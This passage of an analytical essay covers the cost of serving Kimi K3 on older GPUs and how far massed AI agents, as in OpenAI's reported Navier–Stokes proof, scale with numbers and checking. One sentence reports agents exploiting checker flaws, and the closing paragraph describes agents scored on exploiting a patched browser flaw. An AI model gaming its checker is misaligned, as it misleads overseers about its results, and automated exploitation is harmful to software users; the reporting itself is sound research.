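One request uses 1.8% of the experts, 16 requests use 25%, 54 use 62% and 101 use 84%. With 54 requests, each expert processes only one token on average. This limited the gain in the user's H200 test, where going from one request to 54 raised the total speed only from 16.8 to 147 tokens per second and increased the time for a typical 512-token answer from 28 to 60 seconds.

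Keeping an H200's arithmetic units busy would take far more users. Each 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and needs two operations per token, or four operations per byte for each token. An H200 can do 206 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so each expert needs about 50 tokens at a time. Each expert gets only one token in 56, so the GPUs would need about 2,900 requests at once, far more than 16 H200s can hold.

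A larger group of linked GPUs helps because it needs only one copy of the weights. Nine separate B300 servers have 72 GPUs and hold nine copies of K3, which leaves 6.7 TB of memory for users before any reserve. A rack of 72 linked GPUs with the same memory holds one copy and has 19.2 TB left. Each GPU in the rack also holds only 22 GB of weights, compared with 195 GB in an eight-GPU server, so it can read them all in less than 3 milliseconds instead of 24. The rack can therefore serve more users and generate each of their tokens sooner.

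Spreading the experts out increases traffic between GPUs, because most of a token's experts are now on other GPUs. K3 probably halves this traffic because its experts work on a compressed version of each token, with 3,584 numbers instead of 7,168. If the GPUs send these numbers at 8 bits each and return the results at 16, one token causes about 16 MB of traffic over all the layers. At 3,000 tokens per second per GPU, that is 47 GB per second. A 400-gigabit network card carries at most 50 GB per second, so it would have almost no spare capacity, while NVLink on a Blackwell chip would use only about 5% of its capacity.

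### Speed and cost per token

SGLang reports about 3,000 tokens per second per GPU in tests on 64 GPUs with 288 GB of memory each, the same amount as the B300. The table compares this with the H200 test and three theoretical ceilings. The ceilings count only the time spent reading weights, so no real system would reach them. They also assume that 32 H100s can serve 54 requests at once.

| Group | Requests at once | Tokens per second per GPU | Rent per GPU-hour | Cost per million tokens |
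|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H200s, measured | 1 | 1.05 | $6.88 | $1,820 |
| 16 H200s, measured | 54 | 9.2 | $6.88 | $208 |
| 16 H200s, ceiling | 54 | 270 | $6.88 | $7 |
| 32 H100s, ceiling | 54 | 190 | $2.95 | $4.40 |
| 8 B300s, ceiling | 101 | 620 | $10.85 | $4.90 |
| 64 GPUs with 288 GB, measured | – | about 3,000 | $10.85 | $1 |

The two measurements are not a fair comparison of chips. The H200 test took place in the days after K3's release, with no tuning and few users. The 64-GPU test used a setup built for maximum throughput, with the reuse of earlier text switched off, and its figure may include some prompt tokens. But the results show how much group size and software quality matter, because memory bandwidth alone would make a B300 only 1.7 times as fast as an H200.

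Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026). At the measured speed, two H200 servers would write 12.7 million tokens a day. Renting the servers would cost about $2,640 a day, while the same output from Moonshot would cost $127. Even if H200s rented for $0.76 an hour, the H100 owner's break-even rent in the earlier example, the servers would cost $292 a day and would have to run 2.3 times as fast to match Moonshot's price.

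A small operator could probably manage that with better software, but the saving would be modest. Moonshot also has to rent or buy GPUs, so a glut would put downward pressure on its price too, and most people would see cheaper GPUs as lower token prices. Smaller models already cost far less. Huxiu gives the off-peak price of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as $0.75 for a million input tokens plus a million output tokens, compared with $12 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

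The best reason to run the model privately is control. An operator can keep its data on site and freely fine-tune or distill the model.

### The rent at which an old GPU matches a new one

An old GPU is worth renting only if its tokens cost no more than those from a new one:

matching rent = rent of the new GPU × (speed of the old GPU / speed of the new GPU)

The next table applies this to the H100 and B300. The last column is for a hypothetical glut that cuts B300 rents by three-quarters, from $10.85 to $2.71.

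| Comparison | H100's speed relative to the B300 | Matching H100 rent now | After the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing answers: 32 H100s against 8 B300s | 30% | $3.29 | $0.82 |
| Writing answers: 32 H100s against 64 GPUs with 288 GB | 6% | $0.68 | $0.17 |
| Writing answers: large groups of equal size | 42% | $4.54 | $1.14 |
| Reading prompts | 22% | $2.39 | $0.60 |

The first two rows use the ceilings and the 64-GPU measurement, the third uses memory bandwidth, and the fourth uses rated arithmetic speed. The second row makes the H100s look better than they should, because it compares their theoretical maximum with a measured result.

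H100s rented for $2.95 an hour in late November, so four H100 servers could compete with a single B300 server if the software were good enough. They could not compete with a large group of modern GPUs, because they would have to rent for less than $0.76 an hour, the price at which an H100's owner breaks even. At that rent, the owner would do better to switch the GPU off or give it other work.

A glut does not necessarily help old GPUs, because new ones would get cheaper too. After the assumed fall in prices, an H100 in a large cluster could still be worth running to generate answers, but no longer to process prompts. H100s keep more of their value in a large cluster because it can spread the model's experts over hundreds of GPUs. Large clusters may therefore earn a premium for inference as well, at least for models of this size.

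Judging by memory bandwidth, an A100 would generate answers at 60% of an H100's speed. To match a single B300 server on cost, it would have to rent for about $2 now and $0.49 after the fall in prices.

An operator can also divide the two phases between chips, so that Blackwell GPUs process prompts and older ones generate answers. Umans separated the phases too, but did so because each slows the other down when they share GPUs. SGLang also supports separating them. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the Blackwell GPUs would have to send the older ones about 0.2 GB of cache and perhaps 0.4 GB of summaries. That takes about half a second at 10 gigabits per second, so the two groups could be in different buildings.

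How the model is divided among GPUs greatly affects how fast they read prompts. In SGLang's tests with 32 requests on 16 GB200 GPUs, each GPU processed 4,550 tokens per second with pipeline parallelism and 1,652 with tensor parallelism. At the B200's late-November rent, the faster setup would cost about $0.58 per million tokens. Pipeline parallelism sends much less data between GPUs, so older servers with slower links between them might gain even more from it. But a pipeline needs enough simultaneous requests to stay full, and SGLang found that with fewer than about eight, dividing each layer and its experts among the GPUs was faster.

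### Fewer bits per weight

Someone with a single old server could shrink the model further. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a version of K3 with 2.5-bit experts, fits on one server with eight H200s and leaves enough memory for about 700,000 tokens of text. It would not fit on eight H100s, because 2.8 trillion weights take 875 GB at 2.5 bits each. To fit there with a little memory left for serving users, the weights would have to shrink to 560 GB. That is 1.6 bits per weight, or about three possible values for each.

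Compressing the model to 2.5 bits risks reducing its quality. K3 lost little from 4-bit storage because Moonshot simulated the rounding during fine-tuning and RL, so the model learned to compensate for it. That training did not cover 2.5 bits. Errors also accumulate over the thousands of tokens that a reasoning model writes before it answers, so a short test could miss them. Before relying on the compressed model, operators would have to compare it with the original on their own long tasks.

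A smaller model may be a better choice than a heavily compressed large one. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them per token, according to the name of its entry in Raschka's model gallery. In a 4-bit format with scales, it would take about 584 GB, which just fits into the 640 GB of eight A100s or H100s and leaves 7 GB per GPU for everything else. Eight H200s would hold it comfortably. Ergo is another 84 days behind by Raschka's measure, but it needs far fewer GPUs.

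### Keeping weights in ordinary memory

A large server can have 2 TB of ordinary memory, which costs much less per gigabyte than GPU memory. Eight H100s could hold about 560 GB of K3's weights and fetch the other 1,000 GB from ordinary memory when needed.

The link between each H100 and the rest of the server carries about 64 GB per second, or 512 GB per second for all eight. For one user, about 35 of the 55 GB needed per token would come over these links. That would take about 70 milliseconds, so the server could generate at most 14 tokens per second. This is nearly as fast as the 16 H200s in the user's test, with half as many GPUs of an older type.

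More users make this much slower, because together they need more of the experts. With 54 simultaneous requests, generating one token for each would move about 600 GB across the links and take more than a second, for a total of about 46 tokens per second. Ordinary memory is therefore useful for a single user who can wait or for jobs that can run overnight, but not for a public service.

A less demanding use of it is to store the caches of paused conversations. SGLang can move these caches to ordinary memory or disk and bring them back when the user returns, which avoids processing the whole conversation again.

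### One model in several cities

Four H100 servers in separate cities 1,000 km apart could not use tensor parallelism, because network delays would add about 0.9 seconds to every token.

A pipeline would work much better. Each server would hold about 23 layers, or 390 GB of weights, which leaves about 250 GB for users and working space. After its last layer, it would send the next server 7,168 numbers per token, or 14 KB at two bytes each. A line of 1 gigabit per second can carry almost 9,000 of these messages per second, so delay matters more than bandwidth. If each hop takes 5 milliseconds, a token spends 20 milliseconds traveling through all four servers and back to the first, which limits each user to 50 tokens per second even before counting computing time. While one group of users waits, the servers can work on others.

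Responses to long prompts would take longer to start. Sending the results for 100,000 tokens takes 11 seconds per hop at 1 gigabit per second, though servers can send them in pieces so that most of the transfers overlap. A broken connection at any of the four sites would interrupt service for all users.

Splitting the model among GPUs in different homes is much less promising. The weights alone would fill at least 66 gaming GPUs with 24 GB of memory each. At 10 milliseconds per hop between them, each token would take about two-thirds of a second, and at least one GPU would probably drop out during a long answer. Smaller models suit these machines better, since a single GPU can often hold a whole one.

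None of these delays affect an operator whose sites each have enough GPUs for a full copy of the model.

### Power, repairs and software

NVIDIA sold some A100s and H100s as cards for standard slots, rather than on the eight-GPU boards used in most large data centres. A small buyer could install the cards in ordinary servers. They have no fans, so they need a server's strong airflow, and they lack the fast links that join all eight GPUs on a board.

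Electricity is a bigger obstacle. At Colossus 1's ratio of 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, 32 H100s need about 45 kilowatts, roughly as much as 37 average American homes use. The electricity would cost only $39,000 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. But an ordinary office doesn't have the wiring to supply that much power or the cooling to remove the heat, so most buyers would have to rent space in a data centre.

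Failures would be rare enough to tolerate. At the interruption rate of Meta's Llama run, a group of 32 GPUs would be unexpectedly interrupted about every two months. Each interruption would stop the whole group, but loading the model took only 13 minutes on the user's H200 servers. At a 9% annual failure rate, the owner would also have to replace about three of the 32 GPUs each year, and more if they came from a badly maintained cluster.

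Software may cause more trouble than hardware, because developers prepare it for the newest chips first. On 32 H100s, Hyperstack had K3 answering requests with its full million-token context 11 minutes after starting the program. The H200 user, however, had too little memory left for a usable cache with vLLM, because an apparent fault in an early version put 130 GB of weights on each GPU instead of the expected 98 GB. Spreading the model over twice as many GPUs barely helped. SGLang worked after two changes to its settings. SGLang's guide still marks the H100 and H200 instructions as awaiting final checks, and offers one of its two methods of speculative decoding only on Blackwell. Owners of A100s would have to do much of this work themselves, and repeat some of it whenever a new model had a different design.

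## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof: what 10,000 agents running at once can do

In September 2026 OpenAI solved one of the best-known open problems in mathematics with about 10,000 AI agents running at once. An agent is a language model that reads, writes, runs programs and reacts to the results in a loop. Running agents is inference, so the servers can be in different cities as long as each holds a complete model. Someone with a few hundred cheap servers could therefore run thousands of agents too, though with a weaker model than OpenAI's.

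### How the agents found the proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the search. It began on 1 September, when OpenAI set an internal model stronger than GPT-6 Astra to work on several famous problems at once. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups and could message others in their group. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to disprove it.

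Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve an easier problem, the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It used its coding tool, Codex, to collect each group's best ideas for new prompts, and switched the agents to a newer version of the model partway through. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after the launch. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to rewrite it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

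Mathematicians dispute the credit for the proof. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, Tristan Buckmaster was working on related problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from drafts he put into Codex. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the work but cannot rule out that de-identified data from its products improved its models.

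OpenAI's staff steered the search several times, so the number of agents alone does not explain the proof. OpenAI did not report how well smaller groups of agents did on the same problem, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the proof needed 10,000 agents or whether 1,000 would have been enough.

OpenAI has not published how many GPUs it used. It says the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes, and wrote 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried. If 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, each would have written 13 million tokens, or 41 per second, and sent a message about every 20 minutes. Many agents joined later, so the actual speed per agent was probably higher.

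Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars. According to Live Science, they also said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost exactly that much at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, not counting the tokens the agents read. The $15 million therefore probably covers all the problems, and the share for Navier–Stokes would be $6.5 million.

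### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

More inference can add capability in four ways. One agent can work for longer, many agents can attempt the same problem, a team of agents can split the problem into parts, or each agent can do a separate piece of ordinary work.

Agents gain less and less from working longer. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 tasks that a program could score, such as speeding up GPU code and completing Lean proofs. Most of the agents used Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights. On one task, writing a program to label the nodes of a network, agents scored an average of 52.0 after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. When two agents worked separately for 6 hours each, the better one scored an average of 57.6.

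*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that progress also flattened when four agents worked in parallel, whether or not they could communicate. When a communicating team made another 30 proposals per agent, its result improved by only 1.4%. Clearing the agents' session history worked better. On one task, a team with cleared histories finished 15% ahead of agents that worked separately and kept theirs.

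Repeated attempts are useful when a checker can recognise a success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At a 1% success rate, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 give a 95% chance. Even at a 0.01% success rate, 10,000 attempts give a 63% chance.

In practice, attempts are not independent, because copies of one model have the same knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a model has a 2% chance per attempt on half of a set of problems and no chance on the others. Its average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts at each problem would solve only 43% of the set, and no number of attempts would solve more than half. Faults in shared software have a similar effect. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated proof, reports that all 16 attempts at one problem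 posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős failed because the Lean checker timed out.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave each of five models $300 to spend on each of 68 open Erdős problems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, at about $10,000 per solution, and the other models solved none. Further attempts solved a few more, but 63 remained open. If every problem had had the same 3% chance of being solved on each attempt, 100 attempts at each would have solved about 95% of them. Nobody knows how many of the remaining 63 the model could ever solve.

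Easier problems are much cheaper to solve. *OEIS Open* (2026) gave models up to $50 for each of 492 open conjectures about number sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 30%, at an average of $10 per success. That average excludes failed runs. If every failed run had used its full $50, the total cost would have been about $126 per solution.

A better model can also make a huge search unnecessary. In October OpenAI published 372 results on open problems from an internal model. Almost every one came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates that each result took 1 million to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes search used at least 6,500 times as many tokens as one of these results. For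 the October results, OpenAI searched broadly instead, trying the model on about 4,000 problems and making progress on 9% of them.

### When a team beats its members

A team can also split a problem into parts. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Microsoft with up to 1,024 agents using GPT-5.6-sol, a closed OpenAI model. The agents had six hours to rebuild a program from scratch. They could run the original but could not read its code or use the internet.

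No agent was in charge. Each one looked for a missing feature, claimed it on a shared board, wrote the code, compared the result with the original program, and merged the code into the common version with Git, the standard tool for combining programmers' work. Then it looked for another feature. The table shows the percentage of hidden tests that the rebuilt programs passed. Pandoc, one of the five programs, converts documents between formats.

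| Agents | Average of five programs | Pandoc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | – |
| 32 | 26.5% | – |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | – | 55.1% |

The returns from adding agents fell steeply. On Pandoc, the first 127 extra agents added 17 points and the next 896 added only 4. This was partly because many agents started late. Zhan and colleagues launched them one by one, and the last began about an hour and three-quarters into the run. Larger teams were also faster. A team of 128 passed 30% of Pandoc's tests within half an hour, while a team of 8 needed an hour and a half.

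Wang and colleagues found that one large team of agents did worse than several small ones. They compared 100 separate agents, ten teams of ten, and one team of 100, whose members shared findings on a forum. Ten teams of ten beat the single large team by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers tried both. On two of those tasks, the large team did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone. Agents copied good solutions from one another within minutes, which helped small teams but left large ones exploring too few ideas.

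The two studies used different kinds of task. A program like Pandoc has many features that agents can build separately, whereas most of Wang and colleagues' tasks required one good solution. Wang and colleagues also ran each large team only a few times. The teams' forum listed only the newest and unread posts, so a better forum might have helped them.

Their explanation for the success of small teams is statistical. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent tries is

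μ + σ × a_N

where a_N grows slowly, from 1.54 for 10 tries to 2.51 for 100. On the network task, single agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the formula gives 82 for the best of 100. Teams of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, which gives 92 for the best of ten teams. The measured results were 81.5 and 95.1. A single team of 100 gets only one try, so it gains nothing from luck.

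| Task | Best of 100 separate agents | Best of ten teams of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling a network | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Completing a Lean proof | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Speeding up a GPU program (KDA) | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Speeding up a GPU program (Kimi-Linear) | 2.36 | 2.16 |

How the agents are organised also matters. When Wang and colleagues put one agent in charge of the other nine, the teams did worse than agents working alone on all three tasks compared, because the workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it. Training can partly fix this. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a model to act as chief executive to up to eight specialists. Working with the team raised the model's score on a test of mathematical proofs from 23.8% to 39.0%. Two models without that training each scored lower with the same arrangement on 12 of 16 benchmarks.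 Even with the trained model, a single agent that wrote as many tokens as the whole team achieved about four-fifths of the gain. The team's main advantage was finishing about three times as fast.

More agents may not help at all when a problem needs a new idea. *Danus* (2026), which describes a system of parallel agents for mathematics, reports that extra agents found existing routes to a solution but otherwise kept repeating themselves until a person supplied the missing idea. The agents' Navier–Stokes proof used one important idea that people had already supplied, which was to apply a smooth outside force to the fluid. According to Live Science, the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed this approach.

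### A bill for 10,000 agents

Suppose an eight-GPU server can support 50 agents. Then 10,000 agents need 200 servers, or 1,600 GPUs, and 88 hours of work takes about 141,000 GPU-hours. That is about 5% of what DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. At the late-November rent of $6.88 an hour for an H200, the work would cost about $970,000.

The next table varies the number of agents per server. The second row uses Wang and colleagues' figure of 12 agents on four H200s. The last two rows use the Kimi K3 limits from the previous case, which are 101 requests on eight B300s, and six agents with 50,000 tokens of text each on 16 H200s.

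| Model and hardware | GPUs for 10,000 agents | GPU-hours | Cost at late-November rents | After a fall of three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed: 50 agents on eight H200s | 1,600 | 141,000 | $970,000 | $240,000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B: 12 agents on four H200s | 3,300 | 293,000 | $2.0 million | $500,000 |
| Kimi K3: 101 agents on eight B300s | 800 | 70,000 | $760,000 | $190,000 |
| Kimi K3: six agents on 16 H200s | 26,700 | 2.3 million | $16 million | $4.0 million |

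These agents would not all do the same amount of work, so counting tokens is more reliable than counting agents. With 101 agents on eight B300s, each could generate at most 49 tokens per second in theory, barely above the average for OpenAI's agents. At the speed SGLang measured for Kimi K3 on a large group of modern GPUs, generating 130 billion tokens would take about 12,000 GPU-hours and cost $130,000. At the speed of the untuned H200 servers in the earlier test, it would cost $27 million. Good software can therefore save far more than a fall in rents. Neither figure includes the cost of processing input text, which can be large for agents that work with long documents and one another's messages.

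The servers could be far apart. If each of the 2.7 million messages had contained 4,000 tokens, or about 16 KB, they would have totaled 43 GB, which a server could download over 88 hours at about 1 megabit per second. Network delay would hardly matter either, because in Wang and colleagues' teams, a post that referred to an earlier one typically followed it by 13 minutes. Zhan and colleagues spread their 1,024 agents over 16 machines, which shared only text and code.

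Failures would do little damage. At the interruption rate of Meta's Llama training run, 1,600 GPUs would have about three unexpected interruptions in 88 hours. Each would stop one server and its 50 agents. The other 9,950 agents would keep running, and another server could restart the stopped ones from their saved text. A buyer could therefore use old GPUs, or cheap ones that the provider may take back at any time.

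If rents fell by three-quarters, the same budget would pay for four times as many attempts. If each independent attempt at a problem had a one-in-10,000 chance of success, going from 1,000 attempts to 4,000 would raise the chance that at least one succeeds from 10% to 33%. The gain is smaller where attempts already succeed fairly often. On the network task, the formula for the best of N tries predicts that 400 separate agents would score only about 5 points higher than 100 agents would.

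### Checking as the limit on scale

Running more agents produces more answers, but someone still has to identify the correct ones. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is correct, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. From 10,000 answers, it would accept one correct answer and about 100 wrong ones. With ten times as many agents, it would accept about ten correct answers and 1,000 wrong ones, so an accepted answer would be no more likely to be correct. A majority vote would not help here, because it works only when the correct answer is the most common one.

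| Task | How to check a result | What limits the number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Proof written in Lean | A computer checks every step | Processor time, and confirming that the formal statement matches the problem |
| Faster GPU program | Run it, compare its output and time it | GPUs for testing |
| Rebuilt software | Run tests against the original | How much the tests cover |
| Proof in ordinary language | Experts read it | Expert time |
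| Business plan or scientific hypothesis | Try it out | Money, equipment and months of waiting |

Lean is the closest thing to a perfect proof checker, but it checks only the formal statement it is given. A few days after the October release, Leech and colleagues noted that 42% of OpenAI's 372 results had a complete Lean proof, and that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

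Even automatic checking takes hardware. In Wang and colleagues' tests, building a project to check its Lean proofs took up to 40 minutes on eight processor cores. For one GPU-programming task, each agent needed its own H100 to time its code accurately, so a team of 100 agents needed 100 H100s to check its work, in addition to the 40 H200s that ran the model. Agents can also exploit flaws in a checker, and Wang and colleagues had to exclude runs that did so on two tasks.

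Human checking is far slower. First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, brought together 30 experts for two days in October to grade five systems on ten problems each (First Proof, 2026). That is 1.2 working days of one expert's time per answer, although the experts also judged the writing and citations. At that rate, 10,000 answers would take 12,000 working days.

The same problem applies to ordinary work in large volumes. If 10,000 agents working around the clock each finished one job an hour, and each job took a person ten minutes to review, the reviews would keep 5,000 people busy for eight hours a day. An owner of cheap GPUs could skip the review only for jobs where mistakes are harmless or a program can catch them.

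### What open-weight models have done at scale

No open-weight model appears to have produced anything comparable to the Navier–Stokes proof. First Proof's October test suggests that more compute would not close the gap.

| System | Problems solved, out of ten | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, used directly | 7 | $36 |
| ProofCouncil, built on GPT-6 Astra | 9 | $1,888 |
| System built on Kimi K3 | 0 | about $2,000 |

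With the same model, spending 52 times as much produced two more solutions. But the Kimi K3 system cost more than either of the others and solved nothing. First Proof's reviewers found it generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. It therefore lagged by at least ten months in research mathematics, compared with about four months on general benchmarks. If that lag persists, open models will not match OpenAI's September model before July 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released after the test, has had more RL than K3 and might do better.

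Even when the software that organises the agents is public, it still needs a strong model. *QED* (2026) describes an open-source system for proving open problems, but the runs it reports used OpenAI's closed models.

Open models do better when the mathematics is already known. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash turned textbook material into substantial Lean proofs, though an operator had to prompt it to continue four times in one chapter. Wang and colleagues' Lean task also involved completing a formal version of an existing proof. At equal cost, eight teams of ten Qwen agents scored 52.0 and five GPT-5.6-sol agents scored 47.9. The Qwen teams won four of the eight tasks at that price. This is the best evidence that many copies of a small open model can compete with a stronger closed one, but all the tasks were scored automatically and GPT-5.6-sol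 was no longer OpenAI's best model.

Many owners could also pool their agents. 新智元's *全球AI数学大会战！48小时攻破2400道难题，幕后竟是18岁少年* (2026) reports that agents from around the world solved 2,400 mathematics problems in 48 hours on Left to Solve, an open platform with more than 50,000 problems. Some of the agents probably used closed models, so this is better evidence that scattered agents can work through a shared list of problems than that open models can solve them.

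Hacking is another task whose results are easy to check, because an attacker can test whether an attack works. Wang and colleagues had agents try to exploit a browser flaw that developers had fixed in 2024, and scored them from 0 to 16. The best of 100 separate Qwen agents averaged 6 and the best of ten teams averaged 7. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, both separate agents and teams reached 16. Cheap GPUs would let attackers run many more such attempts and let defenders search their own software for flaws in the same way.
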